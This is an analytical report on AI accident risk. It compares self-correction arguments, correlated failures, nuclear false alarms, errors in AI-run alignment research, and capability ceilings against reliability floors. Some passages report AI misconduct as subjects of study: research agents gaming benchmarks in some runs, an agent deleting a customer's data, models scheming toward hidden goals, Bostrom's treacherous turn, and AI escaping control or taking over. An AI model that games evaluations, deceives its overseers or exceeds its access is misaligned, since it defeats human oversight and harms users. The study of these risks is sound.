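After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a delay that gives customers time to undo the same mistake. The main objection to worrying much about accidents is that they often lead to repairs like this. An accident is usually visible, so users trust the system less, the firm responsible loses money and engineers fix the cause. By contrast, a system that works against people may hide what it does or look for a way around the repair. If the objection is right, accident risk should stay small compared with intent-based dangers, even as AI becomes more capable.

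### Why DeepMind gives mistakes less attention

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers mainly misuse and misalignment and leaves out mistakes. Its focus is severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity, and Shah and colleagues consider it "relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm".

Shah and colleagues' main reason is that mistakes involve no adversary. A crack in a bridge, for example, won't try to evade the next inspection. Standard safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on mistakes by AI. They add that defences built to stop a deliberate attacker should also stop mistakes. And because mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, developers reduce them by making AI more capable.

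Shah and colleagues caution that the good human record is partly due to the high threshold for counting harm as severe, and that mistakes can do more damage as AI systems act more in the world. To them, severe harm from a mistake seems most plausible in two settings. An AI system doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and armed forces under competitive pressure might deploy AI despite the risks.

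The point about attackers holds for only some mistakes. Many defences keep out people who lack permission, but an agent that makes a mistake often has permission. DeepMind's plan partly addresses this by treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, with developers restricting its access and monitoring its actions. Those measures would reduce accidents too, but access isn't always restricted. PocketOS's agent had a key that worked across the whole platform.

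### The argument from markets and regulation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on Princeton's reliability measures, make the economic part of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that the firms that develop and deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, that market forces will often give those firms enough reason to do so, and that regulation should fill the gaps.

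*AI as Normal Technology* argues that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using, and that a system must do well at less critical work before anyone trusts it with important decisions. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan's slides on the paper conclude that "we have work to do but we're on track" in preparing for catastrophic risks in general.

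Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise was due to close. They believe that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes. But the market was not the only cause, since Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence. Tesla, which they call aggressive, faced lawsuits and scrutiny but had not suffered a similar fate.

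Critics, including Scott Alexander in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, have mostly attacked the idea that AI will spread slowly. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay that overlaps with Alexander's, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that doesn't show the view is wrong. The speed of adoption does matter, though, because correcting mistakes takes time.

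Narayanan and Kapoor accept that very rapid adoption could leave regulators unable to act until it is too late. In 2025 they had seen no examples of such rapid adoption in consequential tasks. Anthropic's quick adoption of Mythos Preview for sensitive internal work in 2026 is at least a partial example.

### What correction requires

For accidents to correct themselves, four things have to be true:

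- Somebody notices the error and traces its cause.
- People can reverse the damage, or at least recover from it.
- The cost falls on whoever can fix the cause.
- There is time to fix it before the error happens again, possibly on a larger scale.

Errors can be hard to notice, as with a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could "predict" sepsis that a doctor had already diagnosed. Doctors could easily see the false alarms, but finding out how many cases the tool missed required comparing its predictions with the outcomes of many patients.

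Grey and Segerie point out that humanity can't learn from a catastrophe it doesn't survive. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind give the example of mirror life, organisms made from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. The researchers suggest that an AI system could have made this dangerous discovery without understanding the risk if scientists hadn't already warned about it. The example is also somewhat reassuring, because those scientists foresaw the danger without an accident to reveal it.

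The harm from accidents often falls on people other than those who caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor list mines, meatpacking plants and steamboats among the industries that neglected safety because workers or customers bore the harm. Regulation eventually made companies pay, but this can take a long time. Boilers on American steamboats exploded for decades before Congress passed an effective inspection law in 1852. Competition makes the delay worse if a firm that adds a safety check loses customers to a faster rival that doesn't.

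Railway also added its delay on deletions late. The company knew that another customer had already lost data in the same way, but it changed the product only after a second, more public loss.

### When every copy fails alike

Thousands of firms may use copies of one AI model, which can make its mistakes either easier or impossible to correct. Suppose a flaw destroys data once in every 100,000 sessions, and customers run a million sessions a day. About ten customers lose data each day. If the developer needs a week to find and fix the flaw, about 70 customers lose data, and then the repair reaches every copy at once. A firm running 100 sessions a day on its own separate system with the same flaw would wait nearly three years, on average, for its first loss, and would have no other firm's accidents to learn from.

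A flaw in a model may cause failures only when something triggers it, such as a certain date or a change in a widely used program. The model could then work normally for months and fail for thousands of customers within the same hour. The developer would have had no earlier, smaller accident to learn from, and a repair the next day would come too late to prevent the harm.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages. Waymo's stoppage during the San Francisco power cut was a smaller case involving AI.

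METR's repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that AI models tend to repeat their failures. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures could become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for this danger. They imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data, though they consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident.

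### False alarms of nuclear attack

A mistake can be catastrophic even without advanced AI if a simple system has a critical role. Systems that warn of nuclear attack have had such a role since the Cold War.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the air defence command of the United States and Canada, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles and ended the alert within minutes. NORAD then built a separate site for testing, which fixed that problem, but seven months after the false attack warning, a faulty computer chip caused new false alarms.

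On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he had doubts about the new system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. A different report might not have led to war, because his superiors could also have doubted the warning.

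In both cases people had a few minutes, a reason to doubt the computer and the authority to act on that doubt. But when an American Patriot air-defence battery's system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew had very little time and lacked the data links to check with headquarters. They fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, before the army had solved the problem, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

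A more capable warning system would probably raise fewer false alarms, but its operators might also trust it more. If Petrov's system had been right for thirty years, he would have had less reason to doubt it. The overall danger would fall only if the drop in false alarms outweighed any rise in the share that people believed.

DeepMind names military use as an exception to the self-correction argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so these cases don't refute their arguments. Shah and colleagues also note that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment would stop an AI system from giving the order, but a person could still give it in response to a false warning from an AI system.

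### Errors in AI-run safety research

A mistake in alignment research might also do great harm. This research tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend, and developers hope that AI can do much of it. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* examines whether people could evaluate the results. He is most optimistic about work that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and hopes that doing a lot of it could help to automate the rest safely.

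Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are more worried in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe by estimating how likely it is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They ask whether this work could be badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming.

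They think it could, because some of the work has no clear standard of success and people make systematic errors in judging it. For example, someone must decide how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much more powerful one. Training AI on human approval won't remove errors that people fail to notice, so the errors that remain may be mainly of that kind. AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For instance, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

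Even sound papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies test for it. Each has a 20% chance of missing a scheming model, and none flags a safe one. If the studies are independent and all find nothing, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 90 million. But suppose all ten rely on a theory that has a 5% chance of being false, in which case they would all miss a scheming model. The chance of scheming is then about one in 180, and ten more studies based on the same theory would barely lower it.

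Scientists normally correct their errors. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and relativity theory led them to abandon the idea. The belief did little harm while it lasted. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a wrong safety assessment is different, because a company could deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone finds the error.

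The disagreement is about whether a dangerous system would show small signs of danger first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such signs to appear during less critical work. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch, but doubt that this will last. The assumptions of Shah and colleagues at DeepMind support both sides. They expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps, which lets developers test their methods as they go. But they also think that AI-run research could speed up progress until people have very little time to react, and that AI may then have to do more of the safety work.

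If faulty research let a misaligned system through and the system then did harm in pursuit of its own goals, the research error would be an accident but the later harm would be intent-based. This fits Grey and Segerie's description of accidents as a risk amplifier. Both the error and the harm could also be accidental, for example if faulty research exaggerated how well a safeguard catches dangerous mistakes and companies then relied on that safeguard.

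### How well AI did research in 2026

Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that AI does well at safety research that benchmarks can score, and poorly at research that needs judgement. The main experiments in both used Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known problems, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The agents devised methods for training small language models, scored the methods on three to five benchmarks per problem and kept improving them for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

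Experienced researchers had proposed their own methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents had an advantage, because they could try about 150 methods while the researchers couldn't revise theirs. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

The study also shows that a good benchmark score can be misleading. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. The researchers found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by building training data to imitate the benchmark, and excluded those runs. The monitor that approved the agents' code was also Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

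Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave them the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, which were not specifically about safety. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of credit for using the model. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

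The agents had handled all the engineering, but they rejected good ideas after small and weak tests. One tried a few ways of using a model's internal activity to detect a change in its data. When these failed, it concluded that no such method would work. An agent that reasoned this way in a safety assessment would conclude that a model had no hidden goal after a few searches failed to find one.

Both the expert reviewer and the agent's own AI reviewer caught this error. The AI reviewer never recommended either paper for acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI tool. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything, because both papers were poor.

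Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

Neither study found wrong research that experts accepted, which is the outcome Bowkis and colleagues fear most. The AIs' poor judgement currently offers some protection, since no careful developer would rely on papers like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study. As AIs get better at research, more of their papers will deserve acceptance, and any remaining errors will be harder to spot. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, and a company with thousands of AI-written papers to check could not expect its staff to do the same.

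### Which steps people have observed

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from a local failure to a catastrophe needs its own evidence. The table applies this standard to three ways a mistake could cause very great harm.

| Step | Simple system in a critical position | Many copies failing together | AI-run safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious error occurs | Observed in 1979, 1980 and 1983 | Observed in the CrowdStrike failure | Observed in other AI research, but not in a full safety assessment |
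| Checks fail to stop it | Observed with Patriot missiles, but not in a nuclear alarm | Observed in the CrowdStrike failure | Only argued |
| It causes real harm | Observed with Patriot missiles | Observed in the CrowdStrike failure | Only argued |
| The harm is catastrophic | Only argued | Only argued | Only argued |

Nobody has observed an AI system unknowingly inventing a catastrophic technology. The most useful missing evidence about safety research is how often reviewers accept a convincing but wrong result. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could measure this. One team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI's help.

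## Why one upper limit on capability may not separate safe from unsafe AI

Several politicians and researchers want to forbid AI systems above a set level of capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), would instead limit computing power, capping the training of any new model at 10^24 operations and monitoring training runs of 10^22 or more. The cap falls between GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25.

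A single upper limit on capability separates safe from unsafe systems if risk depends only on capability and always rises with it. The first assumption means that equally capable systems are equally dangerous, however people use them. If both assumptions hold, risk crosses the tolerable level at most once, with every safe system below that point and every unsafe system above it.

Capability thresholds are the most common approach in AI companies' safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an "imperfect proxy for risk" but recommends using it, partly because it is easier to evaluate than risk itself. For accidents, capability may be a poor proxy for risk, and it may not be easier to evaluate.

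### A tolerance of $200

The invented insurance firm used AI to answer letters at stages A and B and to settle claims at stages C, D and E, with a more capable system at each stage. Its expected accident losses from stage A to stage E were $500, $100, $100,000, $10,000 and $100 a year. If the firm can tolerate expected losses of up to $200 a year, only stages B and E are safe enough. The table shows how each possible capability ceiling would classify the five stages.

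| Highest stage allowed | Unsafe stages allowed | Safe stages forbidden | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | B, E | 2 |
| A | A | B, E | 3 |
| B | A | E | 2 |
| C | A, C | E | 3 |
| D | A, C, D | E | 4 |
| E (no ceiling) | A, C, D | – | 3 |

Every upper limit misclassifies at least two stages. A *minimum* capability would do better here, since a rule that allowed only stage E would wrongly forbid stage B but classify the others correctly.

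Counting mistakes makes the ceiling after stage B look slightly worse than it is. The ceiling rules out the two stages with by far the largest losses, and the stage it wrongly allows is only $300 over the tolerance. Its main drawback is that it also rules out stage E, which is as safe as stage B and handles ten times as many tasks.

The stages differ in both the system and how the firm uses it. To separate these two differences, the next table shows each system handling letters with stage B's checks and claims with stage C's checks.

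| System from | Expected loss on letters | Expected loss on claims |
|---|---|---|
| Stage A | $500 | $2,000,000 |
| Stage B | $100 | $400,000 |
| Stage C | $25 | $100,000 |
| Stage D | $2.50 | $10,000 |
| Stage E | $0.03 | $100 |

In both columns, risk falls as the system improves, so accident risk gives no reason for a ceiling as long as the firm's use of AI stays the same. A ceiling after stage B would ban stage C's system even if the firm used it only for letters, where it would easily pass the $200 test. The same ceiling would permit stage B's system on claims, where it would cost the firm $400,000 a year, four times as much as the banned system would.

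A ceiling on capability reduces accidents only indirectly, by keeping AI from becoming good enough that people trust it to handle claims. If a firm would hand over its claims anyway, the ceiling makes matters worse, because the firm can't get a safer system. Systems below the ceiling can also cause serious accidents. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an old trading program that would have been far below any proposed limit.

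### Why a ceiling fits intent-based dangers better

Shah and colleagues describe how developers use capability thresholds against misuse. A developer needs safeguards for a model above the threshold, but can argue that a model below it is safe because it lacks the ability to help an attacker. That argument is much less reassuring about accidents, because a lack of ability causes many of them.

Misalignment also comes closer to meeting both assumptions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives three reasons why the risk from it rises with capability. First, more capable AI systems are used more heavily and given wider access, which also increases accidents. Second, systems with more powerful hidden reasoning are more likely to end up strategically deceiving their developers without anyone noticing. Third, a system would have to be very capable to sabotage safety research unnoticed, escape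 its developer's control or take power from humanity.

Greenblatt also offers rough estimates for three levels of capability, which he defines by how much AI speeds up AI research:

| Effect on AI research | Risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Three times as fast | 0.25% |
| Ten times as fast | 5% |
| Fully automated | 25% |

The percentages measure how bad the whole risk is, so at the lowest level he considers it about as bad as a 0.25% chance that AI takes over the world. He assumes the company takes precautions that are useful for other reasons but makes no specific effort against hidden misalignment. He calls the numbers very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems. If the two measures are comparable, METR's late-2026 estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9 would fall below the lowest level.

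On these estimates, a single upper limit on capability works. Someone who tolerates a 1% risk would set it between the threefold and tenfold levels, and all systems above it would need further precautions to be safe. People may also have time to notice the danger, because Greenblatt expects that serious misalignment will probably become plausible well before the overall risk is high. He is less confident of this if people can still read the models' reasoning.

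The estimates assume a particular level of access and use, so here too the risk depends on more than capability. But restrictions on use are less dependable against a system that works to get around them. An insurance firm can limit an error-prone system to letters for as long as it likes, while a system that can escape its developer's control may gain wider access that nobody decided to give it. As capability rises, the risk therefore depends more on capability itself and less on what people permit.

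Fear of losing control is also the main reason people give for proposing ceilings, so any effect on ordinary accidents would be a by-product. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) connects the American and British bills with fears that powerful systems will escape human control. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026 because it thinks that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

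### Bostrom's turning point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous" (the passage appears online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*). He imagines driverless vehicles and military robots that have fewer accidents as they become smarter. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sealed environment, see its behaviour improve as they make it more intelligent, and release it, with disastrous results.

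He calls this reversal the treacherous turn. In the simplest version, the AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. But the AI doesn't have to plan this from the start. Suppose its goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it works out how to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more fully.

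Unlike Bostrom's treacherous turn, which results from the AI's strategy, the accident turn at the insurance firm results from people's trust. The AI has the same aims at stage C as at stage B and makes fewer errors, but risk rises because the firm trusts it with claims.

This difference affects how far a good record can be trusted. The firm's low error rate on letters is sound evidence about letters, and it misleads only if the firm forgets that an error in a claim costs much more. In Bostrom's story, past good behaviour may be poor evidence even about the same task, because the AI may have behaved well only while it had no better option. Further progress makes a treacherous system more dangerous, but at the insurance firm it brings accident losses back down at stages D and E.

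Trust still plays a part in Bostrom's story. The researchers release their AI partly because years of falling accident rates have persuaded them that smarter systems are safer. They mistake evidence that smarter systems make fewer errors for evidence that those systems have safe goals.

### Adding the two risks

A regulator has to consider both the risk of accidents and the risk that a system works against its user. Gooen, in *Risk Decomposition*, guesses that accidents make up about 80% of the risk from general language models, 60% of the risk from agents and 40% of the risk from agents trained by reinforcement learning. He calls these figures highly uncertain. He also notes that limiting a system's capabilities reduces the danger that it works against its user but may increase accidents.

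The table below adds an invented figure for intent-based danger to the firm's accident losses. From stage C onwards, this figure grows by the same factors as Greenblatt's estimates, first 20 and then five.

| Stage | Accidents | Intent-based danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| B | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| C | $100,000 | $2,500 | $102,500 |
| D | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
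| E | $100 | $250,000 | $250,100 |

Total risk falls, rises, falls and rises again. Only stage B is now within the $200 tolerance, because stage E's system is dangerous even though it hardly ever makes a mistake. A ceiling after stage B therefore wrongly allows only stage A, and a minimum standard of reliability would correct that. The case for a ceiling is much stronger with intent-based danger included than with accidents alone.

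The combined figures are also misleading. Total risk falls by about 41% between stages C and D, so better AI seems to be making the firm safer, even though the intent-based danger has grown twentyfold. The problem could be worse in practice than the table suggests, because accidents produce losses that people can count every year, while a hidden goal may produce none until the system acts on it.

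These results depend on when intent-based danger starts to rise. If it stays negligible until well after stage E, then stage E is safe and a ceiling after stage B forbids it for no benefit. Much of the disagreement about ceilings is probably about this timing. The table also counts an AI takeover as just a very large loss, when it could be impossible to recover from. Someone who cares about that difference would tolerate less intent-based danger and accept more accidents in exchange.

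### The practical case for a ceiling

A ceiling has some practical advantages, even for preventing accidents. Developers decide what they build, but they have much less control over how customers use it, or over safeguards such as the permissions and backups that failed at PocketOS. They have even less control if they publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then copy the model and use it for any purpose, and the developer can't recall it.

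How people use AI also depends fairly predictably on its capability. If most firms start handing high-stakes work to AI at about the same level of capability, a ceiling below that level also limits this use, without anyone having to inspect the firms.

A single capability limit is also easier to verify than a limit on accident risk. MIRI points out that developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips to train leading models, so inspectors could track the chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise describes the industry's dependence on a very specific supply chain as a significant source of leverage. To limit accident risk directly, a regulator would have to know how many tasks each firm delegates to AI, how many errors its staff miss and how much harm those errors do.

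Inspectors who count chips measure computing power, which is only loosely related to capability. Developers keep getting more capability from the same computation, so a fixed cap on computing power would permit more capable systems over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who makes this point and prefers a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist had just proposed.

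That measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to use it when they compare models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token (a word or part of a word) in a text of n tokens, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Better predictions give a lower score. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of about 37% and 40% for the right token. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at scores below 0.8. It expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but does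 not know what they will be, which makes it hard to choose the right ceiling in advance.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, makes models much more capable but does not lower their perplexity. A model could therefore stay within the limit while becoming good enough for people to trust it with far more important work. Perplexity also does not measure how often a model makes harmful errors in use.

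### The danger of stopping midway

A ceiling does the most harm if it falls just after stage C. By then the firm has handed over its claims, but it can't get the systems that would handle them more safely. Suppose that without a ceiling, stages C and D would each last a year and stage E would last eight. Accident losses over the ten years would total $110,800, compared with $1 million if the ceiling kept the firm at stage C throughout.

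Developers can often make a system more reliable without making it able to do harder tasks, for example by training it to ask before it deletes anything. If such work halved the error rate every year, ten years at stage C would cost the firm about $200,000. The comparison above leaves this out because it assumes that the error rate can't fall while a ceiling is in force. Whether the work could continue would depend on how the ceiling was worded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes restricting dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training, so somebody would have to decide whether a given method for reducing errors counts as dangerous.

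Firms may also keep expanding their use of AI after its capability stops growing, as the smooth growth of Claude Code's longest turns suggests. If firms gave AI 30% more tasks each year and nothing else changed, accident losses would double in less than three years.

The duration of a ceiling therefore matters as much as its level. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a ceiling that lasts for a fixed period. Countries would set up a new organisation at the start of the period, and when the period ends, this organisation would specify the conditions under which AI development can safely continue. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. OpenAI's proposed limits could also change as safeguards improve.

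Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to slow AI development without stopping it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes his outline for legislation, which includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. If that wait kept the insurance firm at stage C for another 90 days, accidents would cost the firm about $22,000 more than they would at stage D over the same period. Casar thinks a slowdown is not enough and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

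### What delay costs when AI is already safer

Delay can also lead to deaths if AI already does a dangerous job better than people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many deaths delaying self-driving cars could cause. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

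RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios for the United States:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that time | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

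Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that waiting to introduce the vehicles saved no lives in the long run in any scenario, and in some led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, introducing them early saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios.

Self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers save few lives at first. If they drove 5% of all miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 185 of the roughly 37,000 deaths a year on American roads. The large numbers come from later years, because in the early scenario the cars improve with experience and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. By the time the late scenario begins in 2040, they have already been spreading for twenty years.

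The result depends on these assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users of the model must supply the rates at which the cars spread and improve, which the model does not predict. Users also supply other inputs, such as the growth of traffic and whether older cars can be upgraded. Early sales would matter less if developers could learn as much from simulations and small test fleets as from cars they had sold. Consumers also could not in fact buy a driverless car in 2020.

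Kalra thought the right time was probably somewhere between the two policies, because a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths. Her husband was president of a company that developed self-driving vehicles, though RAND says neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

Kalra and Groves studied a minimum safety standard, not a ceiling on capability, but either can keep a useful system off the market. A ceiling on general AI would probably not affect driverless cars, since Sanders and Casar's bill covers systems that match people across a *broad* range of tasks. It would instead hold back AI for jobs that need more general systems, perhaps in medicine. There is much less evidence that AI is safer than people in those jobs than that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

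The argument also depends on machines taking over work that people did, as self-driving cars mostly do. If AI instead does work that nobody would otherwise have done, delay may prevent accidents.

### What a ceiling needs to work against accidents

To prevent accidents, a capability limit has to be set below the level at which people start giving AI high-stakes work, and that level differs between organisations. A limit low enough for the least cautious users would deny everyone else safer systems, while a higher one would fail to prevent accidents at some organisations. To find a good compromise, a regulator needs to know what people are starting to use models for, as well as how the models perform in tests.

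Developers must also be free to reduce errors in systems below the ceiling, and a regulator should require evidence about accidents before raising it. If the regulator considered only whether people could monitor and control the next system, it could raise the ceiling from stage B to stage C, where control might be adequate but accident losses would grow a thousandfold. The relevant evidence is the new system's error rate on the work people would give it, with the checking they would actually do. At the insurance firm, that means testing the system on claims.

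People's use of the systems that remain legal also has to be limited, because some dangerous uses need very little capability, as the false alarms of nuclear attack showed. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, however capable the system is. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement.

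Ordinary firms can exceed their tolerance almost as easily. At stage B the insurance firm's expected loss is $100, half its tolerance. The firm would reach its tolerance if it doubled the number of letters, or if it missed 10% of errors instead of 5%. It would exceed its tolerance if it also let the AI settle just three claims a year, because with stage B's system and stage C's checks, each claim adds $40 to the expected loss (2% × 40% × $5,000).

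## Limits based on stakes, access and proven reliability

The alternative to capping capability is to require a minimum level of reliability. Under such a rule, a system of any capability may do a job once there is good evidence that it makes few enough harmful errors in that job. The more harm an error could do, the fewer errors the system may make.

The formula for expected loss shows where the floor should be. If T is the yearly loss that a decision-maker tolerates, the rate of harmful errors must satisfy

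p ≤ T / (N × m × s)

The invented insurance firm tolerates expected losses of $200 a year. For its 1,000 letters, where staff miss 5% of errors and each missed error costs $100, the system may make harmful errors in up to 4% of cases. For its 10,000 claims, where staff miss 40% of errors and each missed error costs $5,000, the limit is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. This rule classifies all five stages correctly, because stage B's system is good enough for letters and only stage E's is good enough for claims. It does so because it limits risk directly, not through a proxy, but it is difficult to get evidence that a system meets the limit.

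### Targets in aviation

Regulators already set floors of this kind for aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers of large aircraft in the United States, sorts failures by their effects:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
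| Major | Distress or injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The target of one in a billion applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from a limit for the whole aircraft, whose systems together should cause less than one accident in ten million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 types of failure that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

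Manufacturers must also show that no single failure leads to a catastrophe. Both requirements depend on somebody correctly judging how severe a failure would be. Boeing rated unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less than catastrophic and let that software act on data from a single sensor.

No manufacturer can fly a new aircraft for billions of hours before selling it, and the Federal Aviation Administration accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. Manufacturers therefore also use development assurance, a set of checks on how engineers specify, build and verify a system. The checks become stricter as the possible harm grows. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that this evidence is indirect. The checks give engineers confidence that the software has few faults, and they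 infer from this that it will rarely fail.

### The levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the failure rates that each level allows:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems needed more often or all the time |
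|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
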